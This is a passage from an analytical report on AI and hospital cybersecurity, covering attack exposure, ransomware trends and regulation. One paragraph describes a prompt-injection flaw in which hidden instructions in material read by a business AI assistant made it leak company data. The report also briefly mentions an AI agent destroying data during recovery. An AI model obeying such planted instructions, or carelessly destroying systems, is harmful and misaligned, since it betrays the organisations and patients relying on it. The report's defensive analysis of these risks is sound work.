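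High accuracy on such data can be misleading because attacks are so common in it. Of the 16,318 records in the Washington University dataset, 2,046 (about one in eight) come from attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal records would raise about 2,170 alerts, 93% of them real.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital network produces a million records in a day, about 100 of them from an intruder. The same detector would catch 99 of those but also raise about 10,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in 100 would be real, and no hospital has the staff to check them all. Detectors of rare events generally have this problem.

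Several companies sell AI-based monitoring to hospitals, so data from real wards must exist, but no public trial has reported missed intrusions and false alerts across several hospitals. Until one does, the 99% scores are evidence only that a method works on a test bench.

Language models might help with the next step, deciding which alerts matter. In Ireland there were warnings, but the HSE did not open an investigation. An AI agent could read every alert overnight and wake someone for the most serious ones. Anthropic lists automated detection and response among the uses of Mythos Preview. Its published example comes from a bank, where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but spotting a compromised monitor is quite different from reading a suspicious payment request.

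Letting AI respond to suspected attacks by itself is riskier in a hospital than in a bank. Someone loses an hour's work if it wrongly disconnects an office laptop, but if it disconnects the central monitoring station, nurses can no longer monitor 20 patients from it.

### Recovering

Recovery is the stage with the least evidence. AI agents can write scripts, read logs and set up servers, all of which hospital staff have to do after an attack. Agents would probably save some time, but the developers' reports on Glasswing and Argon do not measure any time savings.

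Much of the delay after past attacks came from work that people have to do, such as Hillel Yaffe's checks on each restored database. An AI could quickly copy results from paper into the record, but a person would still have to check details such as blood types.

A hospital also needs access to its AI tools during an attack. The HSE and Hillel Yaffe both disconnected from the internet, which would have cut off any cloud AI service. A recovery plan that depends on such a service needs a separate connection and separate logins.

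Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health in Michigan, told Becker's that his organisation assumes attackers will get these AI capabilities too. It aims to withstand and recover from fast automated attacks as well as prevent them.

### Can small hospitals use these tools?

The main obstacle for hospitals is paying for someone who can judge the results, rather than paying for the model. Argon's introductory price is $2 per million input tokens, so reading 100 million tokens of code or logs would cost $200. But a hospital with two IT staff who also handle routine IT support cannot investigate 300 possible flaws.

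Edathumparampil said hospitals run on thin or negative margins and take longer to buy software because US privacy rules require special agreements with companies that handle patients' data. Experts at a hacking conference in August 2026 blamed the sector's problems on limited funding, weak regulation, and mergers that leave many hospitals dependent on one company (Geller, 2026, *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*).

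Early access may also favour large hospitals. Glasswing partners have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they can use the model, which is sensible for a tool that can break into networks. But the hospitals that most need help are probably the least likely to qualify. They will benefit more if their suppliers take part, or if someone else does the work for them, as Wiz offers to do.

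A defensive AI tool needs access to much of the network to patch devices or investigate alerts, and an attacker who controls the tool gets the same access. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Noma Labs found in 2025 in Google's AI assistant for businesses. Attackers could hide instructions in material that the assistant would read, and the assistant would follow them without anyone clicking on anything. This let attackers steal data from a company's emails, calendars and documents. Google fixed the flaw after Noma Labs reported it.

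That research did not involve a hospital, and the assistant could only leak information. An AI agent with permission to update infusion pumps could do much more damage if it followed a hidden instruction in a supplier's email. Hospitals can reduce the danger by letting the agent read widely but requiring a person to approve any change to a device. This slows patching and works only if the person has time to read what they are approving.

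## Does AI raise the risk to patients?

AI probably raises the risk to patients at present, mostly by making it quicker and cheaper to break into ordinary hospital computers and the systems of hospitals' suppliers. Nobody has measured the effect on patients directly, so its size is unknown. Splitting the risk into parts makes it easier to judge.

### What determines the harm

The expected yearly harm from cyberattacks is roughly the product of six numbers: attempted attacks, the share that get in, the share of those that stop care, the days of downtime, the patients exposed each day, and the added risk to each patient per day.

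Because the numbers multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in harm. Suppose AI raised attempts by 50% and the share that get in by 20%, while better recovery tools cut downtime by 10%. Harm would rise by 62%, since 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.62. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

| Factor | Likely effect of AI so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
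| Attempted attacks | Up | Moderate |
| Share that get in | Up | Moderate for ordinary computers, weak for devices |
| Share that stop care | Unclear | Weak |
| Length of downtime | Unclear | Weak |
| Patients exposed | Up, through suppliers and simultaneous attacks | Weak |
| Added risk per patient | Little change, unless nearby hospitals are down too | Weak |

#### Attempts and break-ins

The FBI and CISA have both described repeated automated attacks in late 2026, but the number of attempts is a poor measure of the risk to patients. According to the Siemens Healthineers announcement in Hodson, the average hospital faces more than 2,300 cyberattacks a week, or about 120,000 a year. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on all of US health care in 2025, so nearly all of those 120,000 must fail. AI could double the number of attempts by scanning more networks without harming any more patients.

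Since so few attempts succeed, a small rise in the success rate could matter a great deal. AISI's tests are the best evidence that AI can cause such a rise, although no staff were defending the networks. Some evidence also comes from real criminals. In the American Hospital Association's *Top 3 Healthcare Cyber Threats in 2026*, its adviser Scott Gee describes a Microsoft article about Medusa, a Russian ransomware group. According to the article, AI let the group build a working attack within 24 hours of a flaw's publication, which used to take weeks. Gee adds that AI has removed the clumsy English that once gave away many fraudulent emails.

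#### Stopped care and downtime

Most break-ins probably don't stop treatment. Gee's colleague John Riggi believes at least a third of the more than 3,400 health care breaches reported to the US government from 2020 to 2025 were ransomware attacks that encrypted data. Many of the others may have exposed records without disrupting care.

AI could raise or lower this share. Two Irish organisations cut off an attack in 2021, and a faster attack gives staff less time to do that. But agents are good at finding and copying valuable data, and a gang that can get paid for stolen data may not bother to lock anything.

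The length of downtime is just as hard to predict. The average cost of recovery for health care organisations fell by 60% in a year, to $1.02 million, according to a survey by the security company Sophos, *The state of ransomware in healthcare 2025* (2025). That suggests hospitals were getting better at recovering before the newest AI tools spread, though cheaper recovery isn't always faster. A careless AI agent could undo the improvement by destroying data that even the attacker can't restore, as JadePuffer's did.

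#### Patients exposed and the risk to each

Attacks on suppliers can affect patients at many hospitals at once. Gee pointed to attacks on Stryker and on the payment processor Change Healthcare that affected hospitals across the country. Gee also said that hospitals and health systems accounted for about 10.7% of the patient records reported stolen so far in 2026. The rest came from suppliers and other care providers. Stolen records are a poor measure of outages, though, because a billing company can hold millions of them without any ward depending on it.

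AI agents could also attack several hospitals in the same week. This is the biggest worry of Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health care bodies share information about threats. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, he describes "rapid, coordinated outages" that affect care across a large area. No public case fits that description yet.

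A regional outage would probably also raise the risk to each patient. During the San Diego attack, nearby hospitals could take extra patients because their own computers worked. The estimate of about one death per hospital attack comes from years when patients could usually go elsewhere, so it would be too low for a regional outage.

### How faster attacks change exposure

A hospital is exposed to a known flaw from the day attackers can exploit it until the day the hospital installs the fix. The length of exposure is the time from the flaw's publication until the hospital installs the fix, minus the time from publication until attackers can exploit the flaw. If the hospital installs the fix first, its exposure is zero.

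Suppose AI cuts the time until an attack exists from 30 days to 1.

| | Time to fix | Exposure if attacks take 30 days | Exposure if attacks take 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 14 days | 0 days | 13 days |
| Medical device | 491 days | 461 days | 490 days |

The figures of 30, 14 and 1 days are illustrative, although one day is realistic for some flaws, given the account of Medusa. The figure of 491 days is ARPA-H's average and is poorly documented, but any figure well over a year would lead to the same conclusion.

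The device's exposure grows by 29 days and the server's by 13. The device's increase is only 6%, because it was already exposed for most of the period. The server used to be safe as long as its technicians kept to their schedule, but it is now exposed even when they do.

The difference is clearer with many flaws. If each machine had 12 serious new flaws a year, evenly spaced, the device would have about 15 open at any time with slow attacks and about 16 with fast ones. An intruder needs only one that works, so the sixteenth makes little difference. The server would have no open flaws all year with slow attacks, but one open on 156 days with fast ones.

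Faster attacks therefore matter most for ordinary IT, where hospital outages usually begin. The risk to devices depends more on how many flaws people find and how many people can exploit them. Doubling the number of flaws would leave the device with about 32 open flaws, and a longer list is more likely to include one that lets an intruder do real damage. Devices have also had some protection because few people understand them, but AI agents could erode that protection.

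Some devices fall between these two cases. When a flaw seriously threatens patients, the manufacturer may have to release an emergency patch within 60 days. If the hospital also installed it by day 60, faster attacks would nearly double the time the device is exposed, from 30 days to 59.

#### What the calculation leaves out

Attackers may use a flaw before anyone publishes it, as happened with MONAI Label. The time from publication to a working attack is then negative. If attackers had a method 20 days before publication, the server patched 14 days after publication would be exposed for 34 days. Faster patching could shorten only the last 14 days.

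Some equipment, such as an unlisted ventilation controller, stays exposed indefinitely because nobody knows it is there to be fixed. Gee said facilities staff sometimes connect technology to a hospital's network without the IT department realising.

An attacker also can't necessarily reach an exposed device. Good network segmentation can protect a scanner for years while its flaws remain unpatched. Where segmentation is poor, ransomware can lock the image archive and make even a fully patched scanner unusable.

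### Have ransomware attacks increased in 2026?

Worldwide, ransomware attacks on hospitals and other care providers barely changed in the first half of 2026, while attacks on their suppliers rose sharply. The counts come from Comparitech, a website that reviews security products. *Healthcare ransomware attacks up 14%* (Diaz, 2026) gives the health care figures, and Comparitech's *Ransomware Roundup* gives the total for all sectors.

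| Ransomware attacks worldwide | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, clinics and other care providers | About 240 | 247 | +3% |
| Health care businesses, such as device makers and billing companies | About 120 | 163 | +35% |
| All sectors | About 3,800 | 4,217 | +11% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the 2026 counts and the percentage changes. Health-ISAC's *Cybercriminals Flock to Healthcare Businesses as Attacks Surge* reports that attacks on healthcare businesses more than doubled. It probably compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when there were only about 70 such attacks.

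The rise of seven for care providers is too small to distinguish from chance. Two half-year counts of this size would typically differ by about 22 even if the underlying rate stayed the same. The rise for businesses is harder to explain by chance. It fits the American Hospital Association's view that attackers know which suppliers hospitals depend on, but gangs could have worked that out without AI.

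#### Why the counts can't isolate AI's effect

The counts end in June, which is too early to test the effect of the newest tools. ARTEX came out in July, and the FBI dates its misuse from August. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, but only selected organisations could use it. Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup* recorded 120 attacks on care providers from January to March, which leaves about 127 for April to June.

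Attack counts also vary a good deal from quarter to quarter. Attacks on care providers rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview was public, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They then fell by 15% in the next quarter. There were 445 attacks in all of 2025, only slightly more than the 437 in 2024. Someone who looked at only one of those quarters could have concluded that an AI-driven surge had begun or ended.

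Counts like these can also include attacks that did not happen as described, because gangs announce victims on their own websites and sometimes lie. If AI made it easier to invent convincing claims, the counts could rise without any more hospitals losing the use of their computers.

Reports of real attacks also arrive late. American health care companies take an average of 3.7 months to report a data breach after a ransomware attack, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup*, so the count of attacks for any recent period will probably grow.

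Even a complete and accurate count of attacks would not show which attackers used AI. There is also no sector without AI-assisted attackers to compare health care with, and many other factors change at the same time, such as police action against gangs and how much victims pay. Investigators would have to record, for each attack, whether there was evidence of AI, how quickly the intruder moved and how long patients' care was disrupted. They would need the length of the disruption because a locked office computer at a small clinic and the loss of London's blood tests each count as one attack.

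### Health-ISAC's report on Claude Mythos

In May 2026, Health-ISAC and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics published *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, a report on Anthropic's model. They expected Chinese companies to match the model within 6 to 12 months. They also expected flaw-finding AI tools with no controls on who uses them to spread across the internet by the middle or end of 2026.

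Their best argument is the precedent of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for mock attacks that criminals have abused since it appeared in 2012, including against health care. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the tool's owner, Fortra, made no real progress against the abuse until 2023, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. ARTEX has since been misused much sooner, with the first misuse the FBI describes coming about a month after its release.

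The comparison may even be too mild, because Cobalt Strike still needed a fairly skilled user. People with little security training had Mythos Preview produce working attacks overnight, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* in Becker's Hospital Review. Attackers still need much more than a working attack on one program to take control of a hospital, but writing that attack used to be one of the hardest steps.

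The forecast about the spread of these abilities has held up well. By July, an open model could break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish, which Mythos Preview had first done on AISI's range in April. The predictions about harm remain untested. Weiss says hospital security chiefs fear that the time they have to respond will shrink from months or days to hours and minutes, bringing more ransomware and outages at several hospitals at once. This is their professional opinion, and it is reasonable given what AI agents did in tests.

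Health-ISAC's chief executive, Denise Anderson, said in the organisation's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* that outside partners and legacy systems are "always going to be the biggest risk". Health-ISAC doesn't treat AI as a separate danger that replaces them. Anderson wants hospitals to patch devices faster and to plan how to take them offline for patching.

### The August 2026 open letter

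On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and more than 100 other companies called for a surge in cyber defence in a letter. Satter reported for Reuters that the signatories also included CrowdStrike, Mastercard and General Motors. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the companies warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" and named hospitals among the services at risk.

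Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put this more strongly, as a warning that organisations "only have months to prepare". The companies wrote of a "limited window" but set no deadline. A hard deadline would give a hospital reason to buy whatever it could install in time over slower work such as replacing old scanners.

The companies mainly argue that attackers exploit weaknesses that have built up over years, such as unpatched software and accounts with too much access. They say defenders can now use AI to find and fix these first, and should do so before capable models reach everyone else. This argument is persuasive even if the companies have the timing wrong, because a hospital would benefit from fixing those weaknesses anyway.

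The letter includes no data to support its forecast, and many of its signatories sell AI models or security products, which it encourages organisations to use. But people with less of a commercial interest have made similar predictions. Gee cites a warning from the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI could overwhelm defences within months. The FBI's alerts in November and December also fit the forecast, though the FBI gave no figures on how fast such attacks are growing.

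Hospitals would find parts of the advice hard to follow. The companies want every organisation to treat the work as an emergency and put it ahead of everything except critical operations, but most of what a hospital does is critical. They allow for this in the letter by recommending compensating controls where patching would disrupt essential services. They also ask governments to pay for defence at organisations that lack the staff or budget. Small hospitals can't afford to fix the problem without that money.

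### Will defenders gain in the long run?

The same companies think AI could eventually make everyone safer. Software makers can use AI to look for flaws in their code before selling the product, and if they did this thoroughly, attackers would have fewer flaws left to find. Small companies could do some of this for free, because the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge released their systems as open source, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

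The exposure calculation partly supports this optimism, because once attackers can exploit a published flaw in a day, they have almost no time left to save, while hospitals can still patch each device more than a year sooner. ARPA-H's director, Alicia Jackson, wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months", according to the agency's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. If attackers needed one day and a hospital patched a device in ten, the device would be exposed for nine days instead of 490.

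Much of the delay in updating devices comes from physical work. Kustosch (2026), in *Security by Expectation*, interviewed 20 people who manage or update devices at nine health care organisations in the Netherlands, Britain and Italy, and three experts at device makers. All 25 recent updates that staff described required someone to go to the machine, often with a memory stick. One organisation took six months to update 200 heart-recording machines. None of the organisations regularly checked for security updates across all its devices. A medical physicist at one hospital said it had about 400 suppliers, far too many to check every month.

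Some manufacturers already offer remote updates, but hospitals in the study rarely chose them because staff wanted to control the timing. One hospital lost half a day of appointments after someone accepted an update prompt on a device without knowing the installation would take hours. The sample is small and the interviews date from 2023 and early 2024, but an AI that writes a patch in 45 minutes would not have removed any of these obstacles.

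Defenders may well gain the advantage in web browsers and office software within a few years, but hospitals replace medical devices slowly. Technicians told Kustosch that devices normally last 10 to 15 years, so a scanner bought in 2026 could still be in use in 2041. The security of old medical devices will probably get worse before it gets better, because AI can find their flaws long before hospitals can afford to replace them.

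### Do basic weaknesses and criminal incentives matter more?

ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, acknowledges in *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) that attackers are adapting to AI, but holds that "the fundamentals still matter most". These include a second login step, a list of equipment, timely patches and a plan for incidents.

The strongest support for this is that stolen passwords and fraudulent emails were the main way into health care networks in 2025, according to the Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report*. An intruder with a working password doesn't need a new flaw, so how quickly AI can find one makes no difference.

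Others put more weight on why criminals attack hospitals. The FBI's deputy director, Andrew Bailey, blames Russian-speaking gangs that the Russian government shelters. For them, attacking a hospital is "just normal, everyday routine transactions", he said in Axios' *FBI's No. 2 calls on hospitals to share cyberthreat info*. On this view, a gang that expects a ransom and faces no risk of arrest will attack with whatever tools it has, so taking away its AI would change little.

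But AI can change those incentives by making attacks cheaper. Sophos found that ransom payments in health care fell from $1.47 million to $150,000 in a year, which should have made hospitals less attractive targets. Suppose one victim in four pays $150,000, so each break-in earns an average of $37,500. A gang that spends $50,000 on skilled labour per break-in would lose money and stop. If AI cut that cost to $5,000, the gang would profit, even from small hospitals that were not worth attacking before. The costs and the payment rate in this example are invented, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 of model usage to take over AISI's hardest network.

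Money is also not the motive for every attack. Gee attributes the attack on Stryker to a group acting for the Iranian government, and such a group may want disruption for its own sake. Lower ransoms would not deter it, and AI could help it reach more targets.

People who stress basic security measures are probably right about most of the harm so far, since the worst documented hospital attacks needed none of the capabilities AI has added. Their argument is weaker as a forecast, because AI can write the fraudulent email, try a stolen password on every system in the hospital and work without stopping. A second login step still makes a stolen password much less useful, whether the thief is a person or an AI agent.

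## What do regulators require, and what do they leave out?

Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but it does not cover many older models still in use. The US health department has put off stronger rules for hospitals until at least July 2027. European law covers more of a hospital's equipment and suppliers, although many countries were late to adopt it.

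### Makers of new devices in the United States

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this definition broadly enough to include a device with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth even if it is not on a network, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation*, an analysis by the US law firm Morgan Lewis.

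A maker that wants to sell such a device has to give the FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a process for outside researchers to report them
- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components inside the device.

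The FDA can keep a device off the market for poor security alone, and a maker that later neglects its security processes is breaking the law. The law requires makers to give the software bill of materials (SBOM) to the FDA, but not to users. The FDA recommends that makers share it with users too, which would help a hospital searching for a flawed component such as the Java software that CISA warned about in November 2026.

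That recommendation is in the FDA's premarket guidance, which the agency reissued in early 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the new version mostly updates references to match a new quality rule. The guidance recommends measures such as mock attacks and controls on who can change a device's settings, but these recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out. Most makers will probably follow them anyway, because the FDA decides whether they can sell their devices.

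The quality rule itself is binding. Since 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation has required device makers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard that emphasises risk management. Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* (2026), a review by a company that sells security products to device makers, reports that FDA inspectors now routinely check SBOMs and how makers handle vulnerabilities. Risk management was the most commonly cited area in the first 100 inspections, but it also covers risks such as faulty alarms, so this does not show that security was the main problem.

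### Enforcement so far

In January 2026 the FDA published a warning letter to Beta Bionics, which makes the iLet insulin pump. The company had fixed a vulnerability with a software update but had not reported the correction to the FDA within the 10 working days that a separate regulation allows. Medcrypt believes this is the first public FDA warning letter to cite a cybersecurity failure.

The other prominent case involved Illumina, which makes gene sequencing machines. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misled federal agencies that bought or funded them. Illumina settled with the US Justice Department for $9.8 million in 2025. Morgan Lewis notes that the case relied on older quality rules, with no mention of section 524B. The case used a law against defrauding the government, which is of little use against a maker that sells only to private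 hospitals and makes no claims to the government.

Neither case shows what would happen to a maker that took a year to patch a dangerous pump. Beta Bionics got into trouble over reporting a fix it had already made.

### Devices already in use

Section 524B applies to devices whose makers applied to the FDA on or after 29 March 2023, regardless of when the devices are sold. A maker can therefore still sell a model in 2026 that the FDA cleared in 2022, and a hospital could use that device for its whole working life without section 524B ever applying to it.

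Makers must still investigate defects in older devices and report certain corrections, and the FDA can warn hospitals about a device or seek a recall. The FDA's 2016 guidance on handling vulnerabilities also covers devices already on the market. But no federal law sets how many years a maker must keep issuing patches, or requires a hospital to retire a device when the patches stop.

A manufacturer that substantially changes an old device may need new FDA clearance, and the device must then meet section 524B in full. Morgan Lewis points out that the law has no exception for legacy devices and that the 2025 version of the guidance did not explain how they could comply. Some manufacturers may therefore leave an old device as it is instead of improving it. Small security patches usually don't need new clearance.

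Extending section 524B to every device in use would not solve the problem by itself, because some old devices cannot run newer software and somebody would have to pay to replace them.

### The HIPAA Security Rule

The main federal security rule for US hospitals, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, protects patients' electronic health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) last revised it in 2013. Some of its measures are "required" and others are "addressable". Encryption is addressable, so a hospital can leave certain data unencrypted if it records why encryption is not reasonable and uses a reasonable alternative where there is one.

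In January 2025 HHS proposed making nearly all the measures compulsory. According to a summary by HHS, hospitals would have to:

- use a second login step, encryption and network segmentation
- update a list of their equipment and a map of how patient data moves at least once a year
- scan for vulnerabilities every six months and run a mock attack every year
- write procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours.

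The full proposal would also give hospitals 15 days to patch a critical risk once they had identified the need and a patch was available.

The proposal would exempt old devices from the second login step and encryption if the maker applied to the FDA before 29 March 2023 and the hospital installed the updates the maker recommended. This is realistic, since many old devices can't support either measure. But the device law and the proposed hospital rule would then both make their largest exceptions for the same equipment.

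Building systems are a harder case because a lift controller, for example, holds no patient records. Bradley's *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025) notes that hospitals would have to consider systems important to patient care when deciding what to restore first, even if those systems hold no patient data. The proposed security measures would also cover systems that could affect the security of patient data. They would probably cover a ventilation controller on the same network as patient records, but might not cover one on an isolated network, even though its failure could close an operating theatre.

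#### When could the new rule take effect?

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has moved it to a list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) stresses that such dates are estimates, not deadlines. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect HHS to adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

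HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes that the rule take effect 60 days after publication and that hospitals then have 180 days to comply. Even if HHS met its target date for publishing the final rule, hospitals would not have to comply until about March 2028, more than three years after HHS proposed the changes.

HHS did finish a separate HIPAA privacy rule in late 2026. The rule's title, as given in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, includes the aim to "Reduce Regulatory Burdens". This suggests the security rule stalled because it would add burdens rather than because HHS could not complete a HIPAA rule.

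### The argument over cost

HHS estimated that its proposal would cost hospitals, clinics, insurers and their contractors about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. HHS received more than 4,700 comments, and many commenters said it had badly underestimated the work.

*The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, the trade body for companies that make electronic records software, reports that HHS allowed two hours for a yearly compliance audit. The association calculated that a single records company would need more than 12,700 hours to comply, or about six people working for a year. Its members would have to pay for that work, so the association has a reason to estimate high. But two hours is plainly too little to audit a hospital with tens of thousands of devices.

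The association supports stronger security but wants a rule that focuses on the riskiest systems and gives organisations at least 18 months to make the hardest changes. It also objects that the proposal could cover an organisation's whole network if one part of it handles patient data. A narrower definition would save hospitals some unnecessary work, but it could exclude the building controls that the current rule already neglects.

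Another complaint, made in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), is that the proposal refers to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Naming a standard would make compliance easier to check, but the rule could then go out of date, as the current rule, last revised in 2013, has.

Hospitals also object to mandates in general. In 2024 the American Hospital Association argued that hospitals were not the main source of cyber risk in health care, according to ArcaMax's *Experts*. Industry lobbyists said that penalties would leave hospitals less money for defence. The association's claim is supported by the fact that most stolen patient records come from organisations other than hospitals. But the attackers who disrupted care in Ireland and at Hillel Yaffe broke into the health service's and the hospital's own networks. Troutman Pepper Locke's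 *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, a body for hospital technology chiefs, wrote to the government to ask that HHS withdraw the proposal.

HHS's main reply is that most of the duties already exist. A hospital cannot properly assess its risks without knowing what equipment it has, and most modern software already includes encryption. This argument is persuasive for the equipment list but less so for requiring a second login step on every machine, which could mean replacing some machines. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office responsible for the rule, has acknowledged the concerns about cost but emphasised that attacks are also immensely expensive.

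The known deaths would not justify the rule on their own. The Medicare study implies about 12 deaths a year from 2016 to 2021. If the rule had prevented all of them at $6 billion a year, it would have cost $500 million per death prevented, while US agencies usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on preventing other harms, such as data theft and hospital closures, and on whether attacks become much worse. A cheaper rule limited to the systems that keep patients alive would be easier to justify on safety grounds.

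### Voluntary goals and federal help

Until HHS finishes the rule, its more specific advice is voluntary. ASPR describes the health sector's Cybersecurity Performance Goals as a prioritised list for organisations with limited resources, and offers a tool for hospitals to compare themselves with it. In 2026, an industry council that works with the government also published two guides on AI, one about suppliers that use it and one about governing its security.

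HHS has doubted that voluntary documents are enough. In 2024, a department spokesperson said the voluntary measures would inform enforceable standards. In its 2025 proposal, HHS said existing guides, including the performance goals, did not give organisations clear enough instructions.

Congress has not provided the money that might have made mandates easier to accept. The Biden administration asked for $800 million for high-need hospitals and $500 million in incentives, but the adopted budget included neither, according to Progressive Charlestown (2026), a local news site in Rhode Island. The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 request included no dedicated funding for hospital cybersecurity.

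In October 2026 the White House instead launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Companies including Microsoft and Cisco provide free services. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the project will also replace high-risk and legacy devices, and supply backup devices so that a hospital can still provide critical care after an attack (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*).

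Those are two of the things hospitals most need and current rules do not provide. But the project is small. Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026) reports that a hospital in Newberry was chosen to receive free services. The project will also test tools for possible use nationwide, according to Muoio's *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (2026). Starks reports that the White House has not said what happens after six months, when a hospital might have to start paying for the services or lose them. The wider plan for state pilots has been slow. Cybersecurity Dive found that three months after the White House announced the plan in March, half of the states said they had heard nothing about taking part.

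Some states have set their own requirements. Since October 2024, New York has required hospitals to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and since October 2025 it has also required them to meet broader security standards. Medcrypt reports that Texas expects hospitals to assess their devices against FDA guidance, which gives the guidance some force for hospitals as well as manufacturers. At the federal level, a bipartisan health care cybersecurity bill has passed a Senate committee, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

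### Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, including health care. It generally applies to medium-sized and large providers. They must manage risks to the computer systems they use to provide their services, including risks from suppliers, and plan for backups and for continuing to operate in a crisis. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures.

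NIS2 covers much more operational technology than HIPAA does, because its duties depend on what a system does for the service rather than whether it holds patient data. It covers both a computer that controls an operating theatre's ventilation and a 15-year-old scanner. The directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so a hospital can keep using the scanner if it manages the risk.

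EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them, including Ireland and France, that they had not fully done so.

Device makers have separate duties under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Diller, Esslinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* that software must follow state-of-the-art principles, including for information security. Official guidance tells makers to consider security and patient safety together, because a protection against intruders could delay treatment. Inspectors have to check this by reading large volumes of ordinary text, where inconsistencies are hard to spot. Diller and colleagues designed a format that lets a computer check whether the documents are complete, but not whether a protection works.

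#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products with digital parts sold in the EU, but excludes devices covered by the Medical Device Regulation. Medcrypt notes that many products used with those devices are still covered, such as companion apps and the servers that deliver updates. Since 11 September 2026, makers of covered products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using.

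Most of the act's other duties are due to apply from December 2027. Makers will then generally have to provide security updates for at least five years. This should help with building systems, because the act covers new door and ventilation controllers. A new door controller may therefore come with a clearer legal promise of updates than an infusion pump. For controllers already installed, makers will have to report exploited flaws but generally will not have to meet the new design rules.

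Excluding medical devices spares their makers from following two overlapping sets of rules. Medcrypt cites an EU-commissioned study in which more than half of European device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of medical device rules. But the exclusion also exempts the devices from the minimum support period, which old medical devices would have benefited from most.

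#### The hospital action plan

In January 2025 the European Commission published an action plan for hospital cybersecurity. It asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to set up a support centre for hospitals, with an early-warning service planned for 2026. It also proposed a rapid response service, and vouchers that countries could offer smaller hospitals to pay for security work.

The plan does not add binding duties for hospitals. It suits small hospitals better than another list of requirements would, because their main shortage is staff. Its benefit will depend on whether governments fund the vouchers and whether the response teams can reach several hospitals at once.

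### The United Kingdom

NHS trusts have had legal duties to secure their systems and report serious incidents since 2018. These duties did not prevent the Synnovis attack, which hit a supplier. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let regulators designate critical suppliers and set security duties for them. The government's example of such suppliers was companies that provide diagnostic tests to the NHS. The bill would also cover larger companies that manage other organisations' IT.

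The House of Commons debated the bill's principles in January 2026. Many of the bill's duties would apply only after further regulations were made, so passing it would not immediately change what a laboratory company has to do.

Designating Synnovis before 2024 might have made the attack less likely, but it would not have given London a second laboratory able to take over thousands of blood tests. The bill mainly covers preventing and reporting incidents, so hospitals would still have to arrange their own alternatives.

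The bill would require an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A private supplier would take a fine that size seriously, but fining an NHS trust takes money from the same budget that pays for patient care.

### Keeping care going

Regulators have focused more on protecting data than on whether hospitals can treat patients without it. In *Statement of Joshua Corman*, Corman told a US Senate committee that most health care regulation had dealt with keeping records confidential, and said that he values his privacy but puts staying alive first.

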